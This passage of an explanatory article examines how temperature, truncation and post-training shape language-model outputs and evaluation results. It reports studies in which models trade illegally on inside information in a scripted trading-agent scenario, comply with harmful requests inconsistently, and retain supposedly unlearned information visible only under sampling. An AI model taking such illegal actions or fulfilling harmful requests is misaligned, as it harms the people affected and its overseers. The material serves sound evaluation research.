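This supports the idea that models give some probability to text they should almost never produce. It also reveals a drawback of truncation, because the networks already gave rare but genuine sequences too little probability, and removing unlikely tokens reduces many of them to zero. If Sui is right that newer models' plain samples are already more predictable than human writing, truncation also has less to correct in those models.

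### Min-p and its disputed gains

Min-p sampling sets its threshold relative to the most probable token. With a setting of 0.1, it keeps every token at least a tenth as probable as the top one, so the threshold is 0.09 when the top token has a probability of 0.9 and 0.002 when it has a probability of 0.02. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, reported that min-p gave better quality and more diversity than top-p, especially at high temperatures.

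Top-p and min-p should differ most at high temperatures. Suppose ten plausible tokens share 99% of the probability and about 50,000 unsuitable ones share the other 1%. At T = 1, both top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.1 keep only the ten plausible tokens. At T = 2, the unsuitable tokens together have 88% of the probability because there are so many of them. If the program applies temperature first, top-p must keep most of them to reach 0.95. Min-p still removes them all, since each is only about 0.0014 times as probable as the top token.

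The evidence that this makes min-p better in practice is weak. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the data behind the original paper, including human evaluation scores for sampling without truncation, a third of the total, which the original had left out. It compared min-p with top-p and with no truncation, for both quality and diversity, at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. Min-p was significantly better in five of these twelve comparisons, but in only one after correcting for multiple comparisons. Its remaining advantage was in quality over no truncation at temperature 3, where a large benefit is least surprising.

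Nguyen and colleagues then added the missing scores and ran a second human study, applying temperature before truncation. Min-p led in some high-temperature conditions, but it scored lower there than at lower temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a large comparison on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tried the same number of settings for each method. Min-p generally matched the other methods or did worse. With a different prompt format, it scored higher for 2 of 12 models.

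So min-p probably keeps text from degrading at very high temperatures, as one would expect from the arithmetic. But there is little evidence in the data that it has an advantage at the temperatures where all the methods work best.

### Entropy, rare content and loops

Lowering the temperature or truncating reduces the entropy of each next-token distribution, unless its tokens are all equally probable and none is removed. The entropy of the whole text usually falls too, but either change can raise it by making a branch with more uncertain continuations more likely. Raising the temperature has the opposite effect at each step, but the tree shows that it can still lower the entropy of the whole text.

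A calculation with two options per step shows the differences for rare content and loops. In the second column, a model picks a rare option with probability 1% and a common one with probability 99%. In the third column, the model is in a ten-token loop, and at each token it continues the loop with probability 97% and leaves with probability 3%.

| Setting | Chance of the rare option | Chance of leaving the loop in each round |
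|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1% | 26% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.01% | 1% |
| T = 2 | 9% | 80% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 1% | 26% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature makes the rare option about 100 times rarer, and a text that contains two such options about 10,000 times rarer. Top-p and min-p make both impossible, while top-k with k = 40 changes nothing because there are only two options. Truncation removes only texts that contain an unlikely token at some step, so a text can be extremely improbable as a whole and still remain possible. For the coin that lands heads with probability 3/4, top-p at 0.9 keeps both outcomes at every toss, so every sequence stays as probable as before. At 0.7, it keeps only heads, so it always produces all heads, the mode.

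Truncation can also make a loop permanent. Plain sampling would leave the loop in the table after about four rounds on average, but top-p and min-p remove every token that would end it. This does not make loops common, because a text has to enter one first. In the tests on GPT-2 Large, top-p output looped only slightly more often than plain samples. The effect could be larger for models that enter loops readily. Duan and colleagues always used truncation when they tested reasoning models, which may partly explain why some of the loops they found continued at temperature 1.

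## How does post-training change the gap between mode and samples?

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, which usually combines several methods. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on example answers. Preference training raises the probability of answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or a second network scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Together these methods usually lower the entropy of a model's answers, so samples resemble one another more and the most common answer makes up a larger share of them.

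### The base distribution, reweighted

Reinforcement learning from preferences typically maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

Here p is the base model, q the trained model, r(y) the reward for text y, and β the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain, the best possible q is the base distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward. This is the formula that Tan and colleagues started from, written without logarithms:

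q*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the second formula for r(y) and inserting the result into the first gives

J(q) = β log Z − β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / q*(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on q. The second is β times the divergence between q and q*, which reaches its minimum of zero when the two are equal.

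The exponential turns small differences in reward into large changes in relative probability. At β = 0.1, if one text's reward is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If an answer has a base probability of 0.1% and a reward of 1, and all other answers have a reward of 0, its probability rises to 96%.

Two answers with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the base model, so training doesn't even them out. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the target distribution tends to be concentrated under common settings, such as a weak KL penalty and equal rewards for correct answers. A model can therefore lose variety even if training works as intended.

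Without the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the model's answers varied. The average reward is the same whether a model divides its probability among ten equally good answers or always gives one of them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to this objective and treats the penalty as only offsetting it. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that good but rare answers earn more.

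### A taste for familiar text

Reward can also favour probable text directly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the people who rate answers prefer familiar wording, and model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p(y)

where α measures the strength of this taste. Inserting it into the reweighting formula gives

q*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among answers of equal true quality, this is the power distribution from the previous section, with exponent 1 + α/β. Preference training would then lower the temperature of whole texts, so plain samples from the trained model would shift towards the base model's mode.

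To estimate α, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters found the answer that was more probable under a base model more helpful, and the team estimated α at 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another.

This is good evidence that raters' preferences and base-model probability are correlated, but weaker evidence about the cause. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organised, and clear text may also be more probable. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the team measured log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. With β = 0.1, inserting 0.57 directly gives an exponent of 6.7, but converting it to a whole-text value first gives only 1.03 for a 200-token answer.

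The team proposes asking for several answers with their probabilities. A model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time, but a request for five jokes calls for different ones. In creative writing, this method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Much of the gain may come from requesting a list. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a plain request for all answers did at least as well as asking for probabilities. Within 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 77.6% with the original prompt with probabilities.

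### How much variety disappears

Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor, or effective number of next tokens, of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models before and after post-training. They drew 50 samples per prompt at T = 1 and p = 0.9. Post-training divided the branching factor by two to five overall, and in some cases reduced it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have about 249,000 effective openings and the post-trained model about 2.5.

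A few words may cause much of this narrowing. In one experiment, the base model Llama-3-70B wrote answers, but a small post-trained model supplied a single word whenever the base model was unsure. The branching factor dropped, which suggests that the base model could already produce continuations with little branching and that post-training mostly steers it toward them.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of variety through the stages of training. They used 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published the intermediate stages, and drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. They measured variety by the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

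| Stage | Think (reasoning) | Instruct | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | none |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 | none |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 | 93 |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced output diversity the most, especially in the Think models, which learned from the output of only two teacher models. Reinforcement learning, often suspected as the main cause, reduced it little. But the models post-trained with reinforcement learning alone were also much less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems compared with 93% for the final Think model.

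Some of the variety lost in post-training consisted of incorrect answers. When the team compared only correct answers, over 80% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but less than 10% remained on a set of programming problems. In story writing, variety fell by 63%, but a judging model rated the post-trained models' stories better than the base model's in over 97% of comparisons.

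For the Think model's stories, the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, even though a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Post-training therefore narrows the gap between mode and samples much more clearly for meanings than for exact token sequences.

### Similar answers from different models

Different companies' models also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and sampled 50 answers to each at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They then measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Even with min-p sampling at temperature 2, 61% of pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8.

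A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers with different ideas would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt exceed 0.8 even when their ideas differ. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often, so sharing a prompt does not fully explain their similarity. Neither team collected human answers for comparison, and the revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that its random pairs are not a matched baseline.

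The teams agree that one idea can dominate the answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of 750 answers compared it to a river. But the other answers included many rarer comparisons, and changing the prompt produced more of them. These results don't isolate the effect of post-training, because models from different companies may also have learned from the same text or from one another's output.

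### New abilities or more frequent answers?

The reweighting formula suggests that rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems makes solutions the model can already produce more frequent. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training does anything more. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and sampled from both base and trained models with temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

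The trained models solved more problems with one sample, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples per problem (k) grew. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

A trained model can outscore its base model with one attempt per problem but fall behind with many, even on a test of only two problems. Suppose the base model solves the first problem in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%, while the trained model solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem (pass@1), the base model scores 16% and the trained model 45%. With 128 attempts, the base model scores 96% and the trained model 50%.

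Lucky guesses explain little of the base models' success. For 25 school problems that a base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the team read the reasoning behind the correct answers and found at least one valid solution for 24. The base model also gave quite high probability to the trained models' answers, although the team checked this on only two problems.

If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, reweighting by the ideal formula can never make a correct answer less probable, so the formula doesn't explain why pass@256 falls. But actual training updates the model on a few samples at a time, and a change made for one problem affects the others. With eight samples per problem, a solution with probability 2% is missing from 85% of the batches. Raising the number of samples to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Adding a weak KL penalty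 made pass@128 much worse.

*PRISM* (2026) describes a related problem, in which training stalls because the samples become variants of one solution. It proposes training the model to produce different solutions on demand. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the general limit and argues that a suitable sequence of training tasks can extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond that of its base model.

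The experiments by Yue and colleagues show that several 2025 training methods mostly made existing solutions more reliable. They don't establish a general limit for reinforcement learning, and the team suggests longer training and better exploration as ways to go further. Learning from a stronger teacher's solutions raised pass@k at every k they tested. The distinction between reliability and ability also depends partly on the sampling budget. A solution with probability 0.001 appears in only 12% of sets of 128 attempts, so for most users a model that gives it 96% of the time has gained an ability.

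### Training models to sample stated distributions

Some tasks require varied outputs, such as simulating survey respondents or tossing a coin. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked to choose evenly among options gave the same option in over 94% of calls. In some cases the logits differed by more than 14, which means odds of over a million to one. At temperature 2 the odds would still be about 1,100 to one.

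*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, September 2026) trained a small instruction-following model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to sample outcomes at the probabilities it is given. Before this training, when asked to toss a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Ordinary rewards can't easily correct this, because neither heads nor tails is a wrong answer. Giving every sample in a group the same score for the group's overall accuracy doesn't work either, because the training method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average from each score, leaving every sample with zero.

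The team's reward for a sample is instead

2 × (target probability of its outcome − share of the other samples with that outcome)

Suppose 43 of 64 samples are heads. Each heads sample receives 2 × (0.005 − 42/63) = −1.32, and each of the 21 tails samples receives 2 × (0.995 − 20/63) = +1.36. Training therefore makes tails more common, and the correction shrinks as the shares approach the target.

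After training, the probability of heads was 4.1%, much closer to the target but still eight times too high. The table covers 100 targets from five families of distributions not used in training. The error is the distance from the target distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance.

| Method | Median error | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
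|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| New reward | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Even a temperature chosen with knowledge of the answer removed only 19% of the error, since temperature can't change which outcome the model ranks first. The new reward removed 36%. In a separate run on opinion surveys and drawing balls from an urn, it removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts of the same kinds, but lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points. The method needs a finite list of outcomes, so it doesn't yet apply to stories or other free text.

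### The same temperature, different randomness

Temperature adjusts a model's existing probabilities, so its effect depends on how concentrated they are. Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 80% and another 20%, and post-training raises both to the fourth power, then rescales them to sum to 1. At T = 1, the second answer appears in 0.4% of samples. Restoring it to 20% would require T = 4.

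Tests by Yang and colleagues on science and mathematics questions show how much the choice can affect a comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | T = 0.6, p = 0.9 | T = 1, no truncation | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 78.0 | 63.5 | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5 | 75.9 | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 | 37.0 | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0 | 50.5 | 19.8% |

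Post-training appears to add half a point at the first setting and 12.4 points at the second for the 70-billion-parameter model. Post-trained models are less sensitive to temperature, but the smaller post-trained model still lost a fifth of its accuracy.

At the cooler setting, the two 70-billion-parameter models had nearly equal branching factors, 1.31 and 1.28, because cooling had removed most of the base model's extra variety. The remaining difference still compounds to about 100 times as many effective continuations over 200 tokens. The Olmo comparison calls for the same caution because Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at T = 0.6, although the base model's recommended temperature is 1. At T = 1, the base model would probably have shown an even larger lead in variety.

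Matching two models' entropy instead of their temperature makes them equally random, but they can still spread their probability over different answers. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy equalled the base model's at temperature 0.6, the trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

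## How do sampling settings change the behaviour a test finds?

Suppose that on each prompt in a test, a single token decides whether the model makes a good or a bad choice. If the bad token has a probability of 30% on every prompt, plain sampling produces the bad choice in about 30% of responses, while greedy decoding never produces it because it always chooses the more probable token. If the bad token has a probability of 60%, plain sampling produces the bad choice in about 60% of responses and greedy decoding produces it in all of them.

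Both results can be correct, because a behaviour rate is the probability that a response shows a given behaviour under stated sampling settings. For a choice between two tokens, temperature raises the odds to the power 1/T:

r_T / (1 − r_T) = [r / (1 − r)]^(1/T)

Here r is the rate at T = 1 and r_T is the rate at temperature T.

| Temperature | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
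| Bad token has 30% | 0% | 1% | 16% | 23% | 30% | 40% |
| Bad token has 60% | 100% | 88% | 69% | 64% | 60% | 55% |

Lowering the temperature makes a minority behaviour look rarer and a majority behaviour look more common. At T = 1, top-p sampling at 0.95 would leave both rates unchanged, but it would exclude a bad token with a probability of 3%, so the test would report a rate of 0% however many responses the tester drew.

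### Temperature 0 as a cure for noise

Testers often choose temperature 0 because they want less random results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. In one of his examples, the questions have true-or-false answers, and the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At T = 1, differences between questions contribute a variance of 1/12 to each score, and the randomness of single answers adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At T = 0, the model gets the same half of the questions right every time, so differences between questions alone contribute 1/4. The total is the same, but at T = 1 a tester could reduce the 1/6 by sampling each question several times, whereas at T = 0 only adding questions would make the average score more precise.

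Temperature 0 can also shift the average score. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions, it scores 67% on average at T = 1. Its chance is above one half on three quarters of the questions, so greedy decoding scores 75%.

These errors can cancel out. If five of the ten prompts above had a 30% chance of a bad choice and the other five had a 60% chance, the overall rate of bad choices would be 45% with plain sampling and 50% with greedy decoding. The totals would be close even though greedy decoding gave the wrong rate for every prompt.

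Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic tests systematically underestimate risk, because rare but dangerous outputs appear only in repeated samples. This objection is fair for behaviours that are unlikely on each prompt, but greedy decoding overstates the rate of behaviours that are likely on each prompt.

### An insider-trading test at eleven temperatures

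*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, September 2026) reports the clearest experiment on this question. The experiment uses a scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published in 2024, in which a scripted history puts the model in the role of a company's trading agent. The model's next message shows whether it trades illegally on inside information. The team drew 300 responses from each of seven models at each temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, without top-p truncation.

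| Model | Responses with an illegal trade |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at T = 0, rising to 53.3% at T = 0.6, then falling |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at T = 0, rising to about 30% from T = 0.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 59% to 76%, declining slightly as T rises |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | about 0% at every temperature |

(The team doesn't place the seventh model, Llama 3.3 70B, in any of these patterns.)

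DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in about one in 19 attempts at temperature 0, but in more than half at 0.6. This 48-point difference is too large to be due to chance, since repeated runs of 300 responses at the same temperature differed by only 3 to 10 points. Even low temperatures gave different results from zero, with more than half of Qwen3's increase coming between 0 and 0.3.

The two-token formula can't produce DeepSeek's curve, because it never lifts a minority behaviour above 50%. But a real response has many tokens, and several different openings can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a refusal begins with one opening, which has probability 0.4, and three other openings with probability 0.2 each all lead to the trade. Greedy decoding always refuses. The model trades in 9% of responses at T = 0.2, 49% at T = 0.6 and 60% at T = 1. A greedy test can therefore find a rate of 0% for a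 behaviour that occurs in most responses at T = 1, if the behaviour's probability is split among several openings. This example explains a steep rise like DeepSeek's, but not the fall that followed it.

Every response at temperature 0 started from the same prompt, so strict greedy decoding would have produced the same response 300 times and a rate of either 0% or 100%. DeepSeek's rate was 5.3%, or 16 of 300 responses, so its responses must have differed between runs.

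Joshi and colleagues explain why a model can give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Because computers round each sum, a different order can change the result slightly. If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny change can make "butter" the more probable word, and everything after it may differ. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one model at temperature 0 gave 80 different responses. When the lab made the computation independent of the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical.

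Wording affected the results even more than temperature did in the insider-trading scenario. At T = 0.7, Libert and colleagues changed details such as company names, tool names and phrasing without changing the decision the model faced. Rates varied by 71 percentage points for both DeepSeek and Mistral Small, and by 49 for Qwen3. Llama 3.3 70B's rate ranged from 0% to 88.7% depending on the company names.

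The three models with a rate of zero also stayed at zero in 27,000 trials with altered wording. This could mean that they reliably refuse to trade on inside information, or that they learned to recognise this published scenario in training. A temperature sweep can't distinguish between these explanations. Rounding a rate to 0% or 100% distorts it most when it is near 50%. Such rates were common in the team's newer dilemmas, which have no published answer. In one about disclosing a financial company's data policy, six of nine models chose disclosure about half the time at T = 0.7.

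### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested refusals on a larger set of prompts, giving four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests from two standard collections. Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of prompts whose five responses at one temperature did not all get the same label.

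| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

A changed label doesn't always mean a model switched between refusing and complying. Across all 20 runs per prompt, the labels changed for 24.9% of prompts on average. This fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, and to 17.8% when he counted it as full compliance. The rates also depend on the number of seeds. If a prompt's responses get an unusual label 10% of the time, five runs will include a change for 41% of such prompts.

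Instability occurred mainly where the models gave mixed responses. Requests for copyrighted text were far less stable than any other kind, with an average compliance rate of 46%. The 15 prompts about self-harm were the most stable. This fits the worked case, since randomness has little effect when one choice has nearly all the probability.

Some of the changes came from the labelling. The judge model ran at its default temperature of 1, so it could give the same text different labels. Qwen2.5's five responses at T = 0 were identical for 154 prompts, but the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them. At least nine of that model's 81 changes at T = 0 were therefore not changes in its behaviour. When a test uses a model as judge, the sampling settings of both the judge and the tested model affect the result.

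Labels became less stable as temperature rose, but full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen doesn't take this as evidence of safer behaviour, because the higher temperature may have made responses too incoherent to help with the request.

### After fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune an open model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how reliably researchers can measure this effect. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two public sets of ordinary questions and answers, repeating each run with five random seeds. They measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

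The average share of requests that the fine-tuned Llama models fulfilled was always higher at T = 0.7, while temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral models. The Llama result would have been easy to miss with only one model per setting, because the ranges across seeds overlapped considerably. In the most extreme case, Llama models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests.

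Repeated tests at T = 0.7 also gave more varied results for the fine-tuned model than for the original. Fine-tuning may have weakened firm refusals without removing them, so that there were more prompts on which the model was likely to either refuse or comply. If so, comparing the two models requires more care with sampling than measuring either one alone.

### Why the effects differ in direction

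Under strict greedy decoding, the rate of a behaviour on any one prompt is either 100% or 0%, so raising the temperature from there can only lower the rate on prompts that start at 100% and raise it on those that start at 0%. Whether the rate across a whole test rises or falls therefore depends partly on how many prompts of each kind it includes.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how the chance of a correct answer changes with temperature. They tested four models on programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. On nearly all questions, as the temperature rose, the chance of success either started at 1 and fell, or started at 0, rose to a single peak and then fell. In both cases it ended near zero, because sampling at very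 high temperatures produces nonsense.

Making an illegal trade also requires coherent output, so the rate of illegal trades should eventually fall too as temperature rises. DeepSeek's curve in the insider-trading test resembles the one with a peak, and declines after T = 0.6. In tests of this kind, a program looks for a valid order in the model's message, so malformed orders could explain part of the decline. Libert and colleagues don't report whether they did.

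Incoherent responses can even reverse the apparent effect of temperature. Suppose that at T = 0.7 every response is coherent and 30% are harmful, while at T = 1.5, 40% are gibberish and 40% of the rest are harmful. If the scorer counts gibberish as harmless, the measured rate falls from 30% to 24%, although the rate among coherent responses has risen to 40%. If the scorer counts anything short of a clear refusal as compliance, the measured rate rises to 64%. Reporting incoherent responses separately avoids both errors.

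This may help explain why the refusal experiments differ. Larsen sampled at up to T = 1 without truncation, whereas Fraser and colleagues went no higher than T = 0.7 and used min-p, which removes most of the tokens that make text incoherent. The models and judges also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Temperature may have almost no effect when post-training has concentrated a model's probabilities. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) compared models at T = 0.1 and T = 1 and found that the higher temperature did not necessarily weaken their safeguards. The paper suggests this is probably because the models were overconfident after post-training. In *B-score* (2025), a model asked for a random digit still usually chose 7 at T = 1.5.

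Yang and colleagues found that the accuracy of base models is more sensitive to temperature, but there is much less evidence on tendencies such as refusal or deception. The experiment by Fraser and colleagues may be partly an exception, because the paper describes its starting models as instruction-tuned but links to the base versions.

### What greedy decoding hides

Greedy decoding can also give the wrong result when testing whether a model can do something. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) showed this with models that had not been trained to reason step by step. One problem was to find the total price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. Under greedy decoding, Google's PaLM 2 Large immediately answered "$60.00". When forced to start with a less likely token, it worked through the calculation and correctly answered $64.

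The method takes the ten most probable first tokens and continues greedily from each. It chooses among the ten responses using the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens within the final answer, because this gap was usually larger after written reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | Mistral 7B | PaLM 2 Large |
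|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Majority vote over ten samples | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Ten different first tokens | 25.1 | 63.2 |

The version of PaLM 2 Large trained to follow instructions scored 67.8%, so most of the ability it showed was already present before that training. On the first 100 problems, choosing the most probable of the ten responses scored 37%, below greedy decoding's 44%, while choosing the response with the largest lead in the final answer scored 72%.

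Ordinary sampling also failed to reveal the ability. Mistral 7B scored only 7.5% at T = 0.7, because its first token usually committed it to answering directly. The experiment therefore shows what the models could do after an opening they rarely produced, but gives little evidence of how often they would reason unprompted. Reasoning models now write out their steps by default, so this gap matters less.

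Greedy decoding can also miss text that a model has memorised. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) describes a model that received 50 tokens from a training document and had to produce the next 50. Greedy decoding got the first 36 right, but the model ranked the correct next token second, so the test counted the text as not memorised. With top-k sampling at k = 40, the model would produce all 50 tokens correctly 16.2% of the time. The true continuation was also more probable as a whole than the greedy one.

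The same problem affects tests of unlearning, which is further training meant to remove specific information from a model. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) found that tests using greedy decoding wrongly indicated success, while samples from the same models contained most of the supposedly removed information. *Leak@k* (2025) traces one case token by token. The first token of the sensitive answer had become less likely, but once it was sampled, the model gave the rest high probability, so the training had apparently mostly reduced the chance of starting the answer.

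### Scores that depend on greedy decoding

Greedy decoding raises ability scores more often than it lowers them. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared its scores with the average over 16 to 128 plain samples per question. On HumanEval's programming tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 58.5% with greedy decoding and 31.8% with sampling. Multiple-choice scores changed much less, and on AlpacaEval, a set of mostly simple open-ended requests, sampling usually scored slightly higher.

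Switching between greedy decoding and sampling sometimes changed which model scored higher. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Qwen2-7B-Instruct beat Llama-3-8B-Instruct 23.7 to 23.5 with greedy decoding but lost 16.1 to 18.4 with sampling.

Higher temperatures tend to reduce accuracy most on long outputs. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested whether Phi-4 could convert nested expressions into another form and back. Accuracy fell from 35.7% at T = 0 to 13.9% at T = 1. The most deeply nested expressions accounted for much of the loss, while accuracy on shallow ones hardly changed.

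A correct greedy answer can be a poor guide to a model's ability. Song and colleagues highlight a math problem that Qwen2-7B-Instruct solved with greedy decoding but got wrong in 89% of 128 samples. Ten karate classes cost $60 in total, and the task is to find how many a boy can miss before the cost exceeds $10 per class attended. The model reached the correct greedy answer, 4, by subtracting the $6 price of a class from the $10 limit and treating the difference as a number of classes. Its low success rate under sampling is therefore a better measure of its understanding than its greedy success.

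For reasoning models, greedy decoding can also create failures. Pipis and colleagues found that OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of greedy responses, far more often than its teacher. If a scorer counts every loop as a wrong answer, the student can't score above 70%, even on problems it would solve at a higher temperature. Part of the measured gap between the two models would then come from the decoding method. In a test for harmful actions, loops could instead make a model look safer, because a response that never reaches a decision contains no harmful action to count. Developers of reasoning models usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

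### Questionnaires about values and personality

Researchers also give models questionnaires written for people, or ask them to choose between two defensible options. Average scores on these tests seem less sensitive to temperature than the insider-trading rate. Didenko and colleagues tested the cultural values of eleven models at two temperatures and found that their rank order stayed largely the same. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct compared 15 countries on six traits at temperatures from 0 to 1. The rankings at lower temperatures were almost the same as at T = 1, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.976. Changing the model's supposed deployment context had a much larger effect.

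Temperature can change the spread of a model's answers without changing their average. Suppose a model rates its agreement with a statement as 4 with probability 0.6, and as 3 or 5 with probability 0.2 each. The average is 4 at every temperature, but at T = 0 every answer is 4. This matters when researchers use a model to simulate a population. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that higher temperatures matched human survey answers better but also produced more invalid responses, and chose T = 0.9 as a compromise.

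Invalid answers can also limit what researchers can measure. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared emotion ratings at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. When models gave ratings, the scores were largely stable, but at the highest temperatures Microsoft's Phi wrote long passages without ratings. The researchers dropped these responses, which left almost no Phi data to analyse at those temperatures.

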